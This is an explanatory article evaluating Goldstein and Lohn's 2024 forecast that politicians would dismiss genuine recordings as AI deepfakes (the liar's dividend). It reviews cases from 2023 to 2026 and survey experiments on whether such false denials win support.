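# Goldstein and Lohn's 2024 forecast on deepfakes and the liar's dividend in elections

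## What did Goldstein and Lohn predict, and why?

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Most public worry about deepfakes in elections is about voters believing a fake, but it also matters if voters reject a genuine recording. When a real recording embarrasses a politician, the politician can call it a deepfake, and some people will accept the excuse because they know that convincing fakes exist. The benefit a person gains from such a lie is called the liar's dividend.

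Josh A. Goldstein and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addressed this problem in the essay *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, which CSET lists under 23 January 2024. They expected politicians to keep making false claims of artificiality, meaning claims that AI produced a recording or image that is actually genuine. They also asked when such a lie would be worth telling and how others could make it less worthwhile.

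The essay belongs to "AI and Democracy", a series run by CSET and the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. In *Technology and Elections Experts on AI’s Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023), the Brennan Center announced that the series would examine how generative AI might help or harm democracy, focusing on the coming US presidential election. John Bansemer, who directed Goldstein and Lohn's programme at CSET, hoped the series would produce policy recommendations. That purpose makes the forecast harder to score. Goldstein and Lohn were trying to change the behaviour they predicted, so their prediction could look wrong because people heeded the warning.

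### The older argument

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Keats Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, an article in the *California Law Review* (2019). The term concerns denials of real events, whereas most of the harms they survey arise when people believe in events that never happened. Chesney and Citron thought it risky for an accused person to produce a doctored recording that contradicts the charge. It is easier to point out that deepfakes exist, which requires no fabrication.

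Teaching people how good deepfakes have become may protect them from some fakes, but it also makes false denials of real evidence more believable, and a liar needs no technical skill to make one. Chesney and Citron expected a sceptical public to be "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence". They expected the problem to grow because making deepfakes depends on knowledge, which spreads easily, rather than on a scarce material like plutonium.

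Others had drawn the same conclusion about elections before Goldstein and Lohn. In an earlier report quoted by Election Law Blog, the Brookings Institution warned that candidates would dismiss accurate but embarrassing recordings as fakes, "an evasion that will be hard to disprove". Goldstein and Lohn added an analysis of what the liar stands to win or lose.

Goldstein and Lohn started from public concern about deepfakes. In August 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about 15 possible uses of AI, and the spread of misleading audio and video deepfakes worried them most. Sixty percent were very concerned, and 85 percent were at least somewhat concerned. *A Deep Dive Into Election Deepfakes* (Information Today, 2024) repeats the 85 percent figure from the Brennan Center. The sample was apparently the 1,000 adult citizens in YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), with a margin of error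 of 3.6 percentage points.

The YouGov poll shows public concern about deepfakes that politicians could try to exploit by dismissing real videos as fake, but not that this excuse would succeed. Someone who worries about deepfakes may become quicker to doubt every awkward video, or may check more carefully and be just as suspicious of a politician who claims "deepfake" when it is convenient. YouGov's question about concern doesn't distinguish between these reactions. Goldstein and Lohn's argument depends on many people reacting in the first way. As CSET summarises it, false claims that real content is AI-generated become more persuasive as AI-generated content becomes more realistic and more common.

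### When the lie pays

According to CSET, the essay examines the factors that would determine, in the would-be liar's mind, the expected gains of calling true content fake. A simple formula can illustrate this way of thinking. The lie pays when

*b × G − e × P > A*

where *b* is the chance that voters believe the denial, *G* the gain if they do, *e* the chance that somebody exposes the lie, *P* the penalty for exposure, and *A* the value of the best alternative, which may be silence or an apology.

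In an invented example, a candidate will lose ten points of support over a real recording if she says nothing. Compared with silence, an apology would win back one point and a denial that voters believe would win back eight, but exposure as a liar would lose her a further six. If she puts her chance of being believed at 40 percent and the chance of exposure at 50 percent, lying is worth 0.4 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.2 points. That is slightly better than silence but worse than apologising, so she apologises. If the public becomes readier to suspect a fake and nothing else changes, her chance of being believed might rise to 60 percent. Lying is then worth 1.8 points, so she lies. With these numbers, she switches from apologising to lying when her chance of being believed passes 50 percent.

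The two chances in the formula need not add up to one, because newspapers can expose a lie that still convinces the people the candidate cares about. Chesney and Citron cite research finding that Facebook users who had consumed fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have corrected it. The research covered fabricated stories, not false denials, but if the same pattern holds, a correction may not reach the supporters who believed the denial. A politician who needs only her own base could then risk lying even if exposure is likely.

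How well a false denial works also depends on the recording. Chesney and Citron describe a doctored image that made Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appear to tear up the US Constitution when she had torn up a shooting target. Fact-checkers could refute it quickly because the genuine image was already in wide circulation, the press was paying close attention, and the fake was poor. The first two conditions should also help against a false denial. A candidate will find it much harder to disown a speech that several broadcasters filmed than an anonymous audio clip from a private dinner.

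Goldstein and Lohn also allowed for weaker forms of the tactic. A politician may hint that a recording could be artificial, or may leave the claim to a representative. A hint such as "Who can tell these days?" is hard to prove false. If it wins back only four points when it works, and works half the time, but has a 20 percent chance of being exposed as a lie, with a penalty of three points, it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points. In the original case, the outright lie was worth 0.2 points and the apology 1, so the candidate would now hint. If a spokesman or a lawyer makes the claim instead, much of the penalty falls on them.

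Goldstein and Lohn proposed three remedies: norms against such lies, technology to verify provenance (a record of a file's origin and edits, often cryptographically signed), and better public discernment, meaning the ability to believe real content as well as doubt fake content. In the formula, norms mainly raise the penalty, provenance raises the chance of exposure, and discernment lowers the chance that the denial convinces anyone. Goldstein and Lohn did not think any of the three would fully solve the problem.

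### How the fear of fakes makes a denial credible

That calculation depends mostly on the chance of being believed, which so far has been given without explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, offers one way to explain it. The following example again uses invented figures.

A damaging clip of a politician appears, and the politician says it is a deepfake. A voter wants to know how likely it is that the clip really is fake. Let *f* be the share of such clips that the voter assumed to be fake before hearing the denial. Politicians nearly always deny a clip that really is fake, say 95 percent of the time. When the clip is genuine, some own up or keep quiet, and a proportion *d* deny it anyway. The probability that the clip is fake, given the denial, is then

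*0.95f / (0.95f + d(1 − f))*

If *d* is 30 percent, a voter who assumes that one such clip in twenty is fake will, after the denial, put the chance that this one is fake at about 14 percent and still believe the clip. A voter who assumes that 30 percent are fake will put the chance at 58 percent after the same denial and side with the politician. Anyone who starts above 24 percent will end up thinking the clip is more likely fake than not, so alarming news that pushes many voters past that point will help a lying politician convince them, even if the true share of fakes has not changed.

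The calculation also works against the liar if politicians start denying nearly everything, because a denial then gives voters little information.

| Share of clips the voter assumes to be fake | Probability of a fake after a denial, if 30% of politicians deny genuine clips | The same, if 90% deny genuine clips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 5% |
| 30% | 58% | 31% |
| 50% | 76% | 51% |

The voter in the right-hand column ends up almost where he began. A lie that works when few people tell it can stop working once it becomes common, if voters notice that it has. They may not notice, or may notice only in the other party. And a voter who already assumes that half of all clips are fake will stay undecided whatever the politician says, and that may be enough for the politician.

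Philosophers disagree about whether voters would be right to raise their assumed share of fakes. Don Fallis has argued that the spread of deepfaked video makes videos in general less reliable as evidence. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, replies that deepfakes do not necessarily make all videos less reliable. Sorell seems right about most political footage. A clip from a public rally with a known camera crew is not a random draw from everything on the internet, so a voter should not judge it by the overall share of fakes. But the liar benefits when voters make that mistake, and Sorell's reply gives reason to hope that they can learn to avoid it without showing that they already do.

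### A pattern that had already begun

Politicians in several countries had already used the tactic by the time the essay appeared. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, describes two cases from 2023. An Indian politician said that AI had generated recordings in which he criticised members of his own party, but a forensic analysis suggested that at least one was authentic. In Turkey, a candidate dismissed a compromising video as a deepfake. The site states that the video was real but gives no evidence, which makes the case a weaker example than the Indian one.

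Also in 2023, Tesla's lawyers resisted questions about recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They argued that Musk, like many public figures, is a frequent target of deepfakes. This case combined both of the weaker variants, because representatives spoke for Musk and raised doubt without claiming that any particular recording was false. In December 2023, Donald Trump accused the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, of using AI in an advertisement that showed real footage of his verbal slips.

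These cases make the forecast more credible but also less daring, because Goldstein and Lohn were extrapolating from a pattern that had already appeared several times.

### What would count as being right

Goldstein and Lohn wrote that politicians "will presumably continue" to use the threat of deepfakes to escape accountability. "Continue" implies that politicians already did this, and "presumably" is a mild hedge that doesn't specify a level of confidence. Goldstein and Lohn gave no probability, rate or deadline. The 2024 elections are the natural first test, given the purpose of the series, but nothing in the wording limits the forecast to them.

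Other observers at the time made similarly vague predictions. Katie Harbath, a former head of elections policy at Facebook, predicted in December 2023 that campaigns would not yet use AI on the scale everyone imagined, and that the story of the havoc it might cause would have a bigger impact. Her prediction is close to Goldstein and Lohn's concern and just as hard to score. A fair assessment has to separate three claims that a reader could take from their essay.

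Goldstein and Lohn's most modest prediction was that politicians would keep dismissing genuine recordings as AI-generated. One well-documented case after January 2024 would confirm it, provided there was independent evidence that the recording was genuine and the politician or a spokesperson had attributed it to AI. A general complaint about "fake news" or being quoted out of context would not count. The prediction would have failed if the 2024 elections had passed without such a case, which was unlikely.

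Goldstein and Lohn did not predict that the tactic would become common, though much of the alarm about the liar's dividend assumes it will. Testing that assumption would require counting the genuine recordings that embarrassed politicians and working out what share of them were falsely called fake. A list of anecdotes, however long, can't establish that share, and neither can a remark like the one the Brennan Center for Justice made later in 2024, that Trump had "taken to decrying any video that makes him look bad as fake".

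Another claim is that the lie works, meaning that a politician who tells it keeps more support than one who stays silent or apologises. How often politicians use the tactic doesn't show whether it works, because they may misjudge their chances or not dare to try it. Cases from real campaigns are also weak evidence, since nobody can observe how the same politician would have fared without the denial. A better test is an experiment that shows comparable groups of people the same scandal, with and without the denial, and then measures their support for the politician.

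## Did politicians dismiss real evidence as AI fakes in 2024?

Several did, although the best-known case of the year differed somewhat from what Goldstein and Lohn had in mind. On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, then vice president and the Democratic candidate for president, held a rally in an aircraft hangar at an airport near Detroit. Her campaign put the crowd at 15,000. A campaign staff member photographed people waving signs in front of her plane, and for days afterwards supporters of Donald Trump claimed on social media that AI had generated the picture. On Sunday 11 August Trump wrote on his platform Truth Social, "There was nobody at the plane," claiming that Harris had used AI to invent a crowd.

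This claim was easier to check than most political claims. NPR (2024), the American public radio network, had a correspondent at the rally, and other people's photographs and videos showed the crowd from many angles. Hany Farid, who specialises in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that the photograph looked unusual but attributed this to the lighting and file compression. He ran it through two models designed to detect AI generation or manipulation and found no sign of either. Social media users had pointed to distorted hands in the crowd, which Farid traced to a low-resolution copy of the photograph. Others had noticed that the side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd. *Apocalypse later?*, a review of AI in the 2024 elections for the Atlantic Council, says this was because the plane stood at an angle to the crowd (Jackson and Conroy, 2024).

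Three days after Trump's post, a reporter asked him why he had made a claim that others had already proved false. "Well I can't say what was there, who was there," he answered, then talked about the size of his own crowds. His post was an outright falsehood, but his answer was vaguer, close to the hints that Goldstein and Lohn had allowed for as a weaker form of the tactic.

Jackson and Conroy point out that Trump "was doing something subtly different" from what the theory of the liar's dividend describes. He was denying photographic evidence of his opponent's popularity, whereas Goldstein and Lohn expected politicians to use the threat of deepfakes to escape accountability for their own actions. The case supports their general idea that AI gives people a handy reason to reject genuine images, but it is not an example of the behaviour they forecast.

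Trump's claim also fits poorly with the calculation Goldstein and Lohn attributed to the liar, since it was almost certain to be exposed as false. Trump evidently did not expect exposure to hurt him much. Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought the claim probably resonated with people who already believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election. A correction from NPR or a Berkeley professor would do Trump little harm with that audience. Senator Bernie Sanders suspected that Trump wanted to persuade supporters that a televised crowd did not exist so that he could more easily persuade them later that election returns were fraudulent. Trump won in November, so he had no need to dispute the returns.

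### Politicians on their own conduct

Mark Robinson's motive was much closer to the one in the forecast. Robinson was the Republican lieutenant governor of North Carolina and his party's candidate for governor. On 19 September 2024 CNN reported that he had written dozens of offensive comments on a pornography forum, including one in which the writer called himself a "black NAZI". *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), a review of the campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that Robinson blamed AI. An expert told a local television station, WFMY, that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible". The comments were dated from 2008 to 2012, years before AI could write convincing posts, so a forger would have had to insert them into the forum's old pages as well as write them.

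Robinson faced damaging evidence about himself and blamed AI, but the evidence was text, not a recording or an image. That difference matters in experiments. It also affects how much his excuse depended on AI, since anyone can type a forum post in somebody else's name. A politician in 2010 could have said that an enemy had done so, or that someone had hacked his account. The *Washington Post* called Robinson's response the 2024 version of the "I-was-hacked defense" in a headline.

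Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, that politicians have always tried to discredit accurate information that hurts them, using whatever excuse their culture makes available. AI adds another excuse, but Simon and Altay doubt that it gives liars more than a marginal advantage over "plain old lying". That seems right for Robinson's forum posts. It is less convincing for recordings, because a politician caught on clear video twenty years ago had few plausible ways to deny what it showed.

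In March 2024, Democrats in the House of Representatives showed a video montage of Trump's verbal slips at a hearing, and he responded that they had used AI against him. The clips came from his real public appearances. He had made the same complaint about a Lincoln Project advertisement in December 2023. The hearing montage is the closest American case from 2024 to the forecast, because a politician explicitly dismissed genuine footage of his own behaviour as AI. But the stakes were small. Trump was widely known to misspeak at times, and a voter who believed his denial could still have seen it in plenty of other footage. Goldstein and Lohn warned about evidence of wrongdoing, where the public may have only the recording.

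The stakes were much higher for Roger Stone, a political operative and longtime Trump ally. In January 2024, the month the essay appeared, he dismissed a potentially incriminating audio recording as AI-generated. Jackson and Conroy cite his denial as early evidence that AI tools are adding ambiguity to politics. If the recording is genuine, he told the kind of lie the essay describes, though he is an operative and not a candidate. Until an independent examination establishes whether it is genuine, the case belongs among the unresolved disputes rather than in a count of false claims.

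### When the politician is right

Some recordings that politicians call fake really are fake. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A street magician in New Orleans said he had made the audio in 20 minutes for a dollar, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

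Honest and dishonest denials of this kind sound the same. A search of news reports for politicians saying "that's AI" would therefore find Biden's defenders as well as Robinson, and someone would have to check the facts behind each statement before counting it. Proven fakes like the Biden call also make later false denials more believable.

Even so, the fakes were fewer and less influential than many people had feared. Tuquero reports that the "anticipated avalanche" of AI-driven misinformation never materialised in the American campaign. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in a report on the year's elections that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation. False claims that real material was AI-generated still appeared, because they depend on the public's fear of fakes rather than on how many circulate.

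Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, partly credits the good outcome to the alarm beforehand. Sixteen states passed laws about AI in elections, many requiring labels on synthetic media, and OpenAI stopped its tools from generating images of real people. These measures can't have done much to prevent false denials, though, because they restrict people who make or spread fakes, not candidates who claim a real photograph was made by AI.

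### How common was it?

Nobody knows, and the several reviews of AI in the 2024 elections by researchers and journalists don't settle the question. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covers every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, and many of those were campaigns using AI to improve their material. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

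They concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem. That conclusion does not apply to the liar's dividend, which they call a real danger but set aside as a separate subject.

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, doubt that anybody has the data for firm conclusions, reassuring or otherwise. Their team at New York University tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in American political communication and collected 71 examples. They had hoped political consultants would contribute, but the consultants sent very few. Google and Meta label some political advertisements that use AI, but their downloadable records left the label out, so research assistants had to search the advertisements by hand for it, a small grey line of text. A team at Purdue that also collected posts by ordinary users, going back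 to 2017, found just under 500 examples. Brennen and colleagues consider even that collection far from representative.

Better access to the platforms' data would improve all of these archives, but they still couldn't test Goldstein and Lohn's forecast, because they collect only content made with AI. Even a perfect archive of this kind would leave out the photograph of Harris's crowd, the montage of Trump's slips and Robinson's posts, since none of them was made with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 genuine recordings embarrassed American politicians in 2024. If the politicians falsely blamed AI for six of them, the rate would be 3 percent. If they blamed AI for 60, the rate would be 30 percent and the liar's dividend would be a central fact of the campaign, but the New York archive would still hold the same 71 examples.

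Broader reviews of the year do not fill the gap. Tuquero mentions three false claims of AI: the crowd, Robinson's posts and the Lincoln Project montage, the last of which dates from 2023. She gives them as examples in an article on another subject and does not attempt a full list. The Brennan Center published Goldstein and Lohn's essay, so it had as much reason as anyone to look for such cases. Its *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* describes the liar's dividend as a long-term danger but gives no example from 2024. Another Brennan Center publication, *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025), opens with a list of ways people used AI during the campaign, from foreign copycat news sites to the translation of campaign material. The list does not include false claims that real content was AI. This is weak evidence that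 such claims were rare, since a writer describing uses of AI can easily overlook a tactic that involves none.

A proper count would have to start with a list of genuine recordings that embarrassed politicians, chosen without regard to how the politicians responded. Researchers could then record whether each politician stayed silent, apologized, claimed the clip was out of context, or claimed AI made it. Starting with reported denials would skew the count, because journalists are far more likely to report a brazen denial than a politician's silence. The list would also need to include local races. Jackson and Conroy warn that local newspapers are disappearing and that deception may do more damage where few reporters remain to refute it. The same shortage of reporters would make a false denial in a county election easy to miss.

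Forensic services could supply part of the answer. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists and fact-checkers with experts who can examine suspicious files. Some of these files will turn out to be genuine, so the caseload can show that false suspicions occur and what kinds of recordings attract them. It can't show what share of all embarrassing recordings politicians deny, because people send in the hard cases and not those that are easy to check. The crowd in the Harris photograph, for example, could be confirmed without forensic analysis.

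Experts can also misjudge whether something is AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the *WIRED* database listed a video as AI-generated when it used a hired actor. The mistake was innocent, and the video was still deceptive, but it shows why anyone counting false claims that real content is AI-generated would need to check every item carefully.

### What the results can't show

Robinson lost the governor's race by about 15 points, and Trump won the presidency. Neither result shows whether blaming AI helped the candidate, hurt him, or made no difference.

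Voters learned of Robinson's posts and his denial at almost the same time, so any change in his support combines the damage from the scandal with any effect of the denial. If his support fell by four points, the scandal might have lowered it by seven and the denial raised it by three. Polls would show the same drop if the scandal had lowered it by three and voters' reaction to a ridiculous excuse had lowered it by one more. Robinson was also behind before CNN published anything, so he could have lost badly even if the denial helped him.

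The effect of Trump's denial is even harder to measure, because the crowd photograph was a minor episode in a long campaign. The Brennan Center reports that no one has identified a direct, measurable effect on election results even from the AI-made fakes of 2024, some of which reached very large audiences. Simon and Altay add that party loyalty, economic circumstances and personal experience shape votes far more than any single message. If one denial swayed a few thousand undecided people, the change would be too small to detect in the national total.

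Simon and Altay conclude that the risk of a liar's dividend is real, but that systematic research "has yet to demonstrate any widespread success" for the AI defence in reshaping major political narratives. Researchers had hardly begun to study the question in real campaigns, so one would expect no demonstration from 2024 whether or not the tactic worked. Simon and Altay's reasons for doubting its effect are more persuasive. They expect partisans to accept a denial that suits their side with or without evidence, and other people to reject one that clashes with what they can readily verify. The response to the Harris photograph fits that description, but it is a single case, and the rally was well documented, which made the denial easy to check.

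### After 2024

In September 2025 Trump, by then president again, gave the clearest statement of the tactic by any politician. A video was circulating that showed someone throwing objects from an upper window of the White House. His staff had already indicated to reporters that it was real and showed routine maintenance, but Trump told reporters it was probably AI. He then added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. He may have been joking, and the incident was trivial, but he described Goldstein and Lohn's mechanism just after demonstrating it.

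On the same day, Trump published footage of an American military strike on a boat that he said had come from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister suggested that the video was AI-generated, though the American government acknowledged the strike. Like Trump's claim about the crowd, this suggestion cast doubt on an opponent's material, but it was made in an international dispute, while the essay was about election campaigns.

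AI-made political advertising had become much more common by the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections to the US Congress. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts worried voters would begin to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes. The Senate race in Texas shows how much harder it would now be to count the times politicians dismiss real evidence as AI fakes. *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes advertisements by a conservative group that used AI to attack Talarico, the Democratic candidate. His campaign objected to these advertisements, but the content it objected to had in fact been made with AI.

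In October an activist published a telephone recording in which a woman at an Ohio mental health centre appeared to confirm that the centre had just discharged Talarico as a patient. According to Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026), the centre said it had never treated him. Talarico said he had never been to Ohio, and his campaign called the story a lie. These denials are about the facts, not AI, and the centre's statement is much better evidence than a candidate's opinion of an audio file. A careless count of politicians who reject recordings could still include this case.

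Two other disputes from late 2026 remain open. After riots in France on 17 October, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images and false narratives about the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the news agency AFP, notes that he did not identify the images he meant. He may well have been right about some of them, but people had also filmed real violence. Because he named no specific image, nobody can check his accusation, and it casts some doubt on all the footage.

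On 4 December, the office of Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass said that a circulating audio clip was an AI-generated imitation of her voice, according to a statement carried by Newsroom America. Cheap voice cloning makes this claim plausible, but it would make the same claim plausible if the clip were real, so the statement alone can't establish that the clip is fake.

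## Does calling real evidence a deepfake work?

Calling real evidence fake works against written reports of a scandal, at least in surveys, but the results for video are mixed. Researchers ran the main experiments before realistic video generators became widely available.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first and largest set of these experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 15,287 American adults in five studies between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Most participants (11,820) read about the remarks. In two of the studies, another 3,467 watched them on video, and the written version was a transcript of the clip.

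Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. These responses included two kinds of false claim. The first, informational uncertainty, means telling the public that nobody can know what is real any more. One model for it was Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". The second, oppositional rallying, means blaming opponents or the media for the alleged fake so that supporters rally behind the politician. One model for this was Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called damaging tapes of himself phony, though experts had confirmed them, and accused his opponents of releasing them to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

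In four of the studies, a comparison group saw no response from the politician. In the other study, the alternatives were an apology and a plain denial. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate money. Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers into one score and reported differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call a difference of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

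### Written reports

| Fieldwork | Evidence | Response compared with the false claim | Gain from informational uncertainty | Gain from oppositional rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | Silence | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | Silence | Not significant | Not significant |
| October 2021 | Text | Apology | 0.10 | Not tested |
| November 2022 | Text | Silence | 0.24 | 0.21 |
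| November 2022 | Video | Silence | Not significant | 0.14 |
| Four studies pooled | Text | Silence | 0.17 | 0.21 |

In February 2021, 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read either false claim. When the researchers repeated the study in November 2022, the figures were 58 percent with no response and about 49 percent with a false claim.

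Informational uncertainty and oppositional rallying both worked on independents and on members of both parties. Schiff and colleagues had expected the first to work best on independents and the second on the politician's own party. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, even though the message attacked their side. But opponents' support started so low that the average one moved only from strongly disagreeing to disagreeing with statements of support, which gains a politician few votes.

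These results are solid but only partly about deepfakes. In the text versions, the politician called the story false and misleading. The politician alleged a deepfake only in the video versions, where the lie mostly failed. So the strongest evidence for a liar's dividend concerns an accusation politicians could have made long before AI.

The October 2021 study also gives reason to doubt that calling a story misinformation works much better than plainly denying it. A false claim of misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, while a plain denial did not do significantly better than an apology. But the false claim beat the plain denial by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. That fits Simon and Altay's view that AI gives a liar little advantage over ordinary lying. Alternatively, plain denials may themselves work better now that people distrust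 what they read. Schiff and colleagues raise this possibility, but their design can't test it.

It is also unclear why the lie raises support. In the earlier studies, support for the politician rose even though belief in the scandal did not measurably fall. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question was ambiguous, since "the story" could mean the scandal or the politician's version of it. In another study in November 2022, they asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Belief then fell from 44 percent to 36 percent after the uncertainty message and to 35 percent after the rallying message. Some people evidently changed their minds about the facts, though others may have just liked a politician who fought back.

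Participants who read a false claim did not trust the media less than those who read no response. Trust had little room to fall, because only 23 to 33 percent of the comparison groups trusted the media. In the October 2021 study, trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, but this may be because the apology raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

### Video

The reassuring finding that the lie fails against video comes from the February 2021 study, in which neither strategy produced a significant gain against video and both did significantly worse than against text. In the November 2022 repeat, however, oppositional rallying did work against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but can't say which mattered. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22 percent to 8 percent, the fieldwork came just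 after the midterm elections, when partisan feelings are strong, and they had recruited through a different survey company.

The failures don't rule out a small dividend. In February 2021, roughly 420 people saw each combination of video and response. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the researchers could easily have missed a gain of 0.1.

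The wording may also explain part of the gap between text and video. Calling a video a deepfake accuses someone of deliberately faking it, which is a more serious accusation than calling a story misleading. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the two accusations separately. They showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of Frans Timmermans speaking for the European Commission about its climate plan, the Green Deal. Some participants then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible, but both accusations lowered the video's credibility by a similar amount, and the effect remained three days later.

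Neither accusation reduced support for the Green Deal. People can come to doubt a video without changing their political opinion in the way the accuser wants. But the Dutch experiment is closer to Trump's attack on Harris's crowd photograph than to a politician's self-defence, because the accusation came from a third party and the video showed no misconduct.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a large dividend for video. They thought Schiff and colleagues had underestimated the lie's effect because half of the clips in that study were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. In early 2024 they therefore showed German participants short clips of two little-known American politicians, Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic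 state representative in Connecticut. Both clips were genuine, and in both the politician slurred and paused. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake, which used the uncertainty strategy. Neither politician had made these statements.

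After exclusions, 182 people, most of them students, rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The difference is about one standard deviation, several times larger than any difference in the American studies.

Participants also judged whether someone had technically manipulated the video, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. The deepfake claim raised the average from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey. After reading the claim, people leaned towards thinking Phelan's video was fake and were roughly undecided about Comey's. Even without the claim, Phelan's average was surprisingly high, since those participants had just read his supposed apology for the behaviour in the clip.

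Most of the gain in leadership ratings came from something other than people believing the video was fake. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that falsely calling the video a deepfake raised ratings by 1.22 points in total, and that only about 0.20 of this came from people believing it was fake. The estimate is rough because they measured belief with a single question, which tends to understate its role, and because they assigned people to different statements rather than different beliefs. But even if belief accounted for twice as much, about two thirds of the gain would have come from something else.

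### Silence or an apology

The apparent benefit of alleging a deepfake may instead reflect the harm done by an apology. A politician who apologises for giving a speech drunk has confirmed the allegation. In an invented example, viewers rate a silent politician at 4, one who apologises at 3 and one who alleges a deepfake at 4. An experiment would correctly find no dividend if it compared the deepfake claim with silence, and a one-point dividend if it compared the claim with an apology.

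Goldstein and Lohn's calculating liar needs a false deepfake claim to work better than silence, not just better than an apology, because silence carries no risk of exposure. Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that future experiments could add a group that sees no response.

But the choice of comparison probably doesn't explain everything. Schiff and colleagues also compared a false claim with an apology in October 2021, and the gain was only about a tenth as large. In their other studies, the uncertainty message beat silence by 0.17. An apology may therefore have done slightly better than silence, although the figures come from separate samples and the difference is small. If that was also true in the German experiment, the deepfake claim would have beaten silence by even more than it beat the apology, and the two teams would really disagree about video.

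There are good reasons to think an apology did worse in the German case. Someone can regret an offensive remark and still seem capable, but drunkenness at work bears directly on competence, which is what Grohmann and colleagues measured. Their participants also knew nothing else about Phelan or Comey and had no party to defend, so a short statement could change their opinion a lot. American voters judging their own governor would know much more about him or her. Slurred speech is also easier to fake than an offensive sentence, since slowing down a recording can produce it.

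The two results are compatible, but the German result is weaker evidence that politicians should lie. It shows that calling a genuine video a deepfake can make some people doubt it, and that a politician who does this looks better than one who confesses.

### After realistic video generators

Schiff and colleagues finished their fieldwork in 2022. AI video has since improved so much that people may now doubt real footage even before a politician calls it fake. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested this with 87 people, who each watched 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips without sound. Participants recognised the real clips as real only 64 percent of the time, and real clips of natural scenery about 48 percent of the time. They judged clips made with Google's Veo 3 generator to be real about 57 percent of the time, just seven percentage points below the figure for real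 clips.

These people knew that some clips were artificial and were looking for them. The clips showed landscapes, film scenes and historical footage, not politicians in trouble. In ordinary life, viewers would be less suspicious and would have clues from the source. Even so, the result weakens the argument that real video is hard to dismiss as fake because people doubt that anyone could fake it.

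Watching AI-generated videos may itself make people doubt authentic ones. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated and another group human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the authentic ones and less confidence in their own judgement.

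None of these participants heard a politician deny anything, so the size of the dividend today is still unknown. More suspicion should make a denial easier to believe, as in the Bayesian example. But it should also help politicians who say nothing, because viewers may already suspect that the clip is fake. The advantage of lying over staying silent could therefore grow less than general doubt does, or even shrink.

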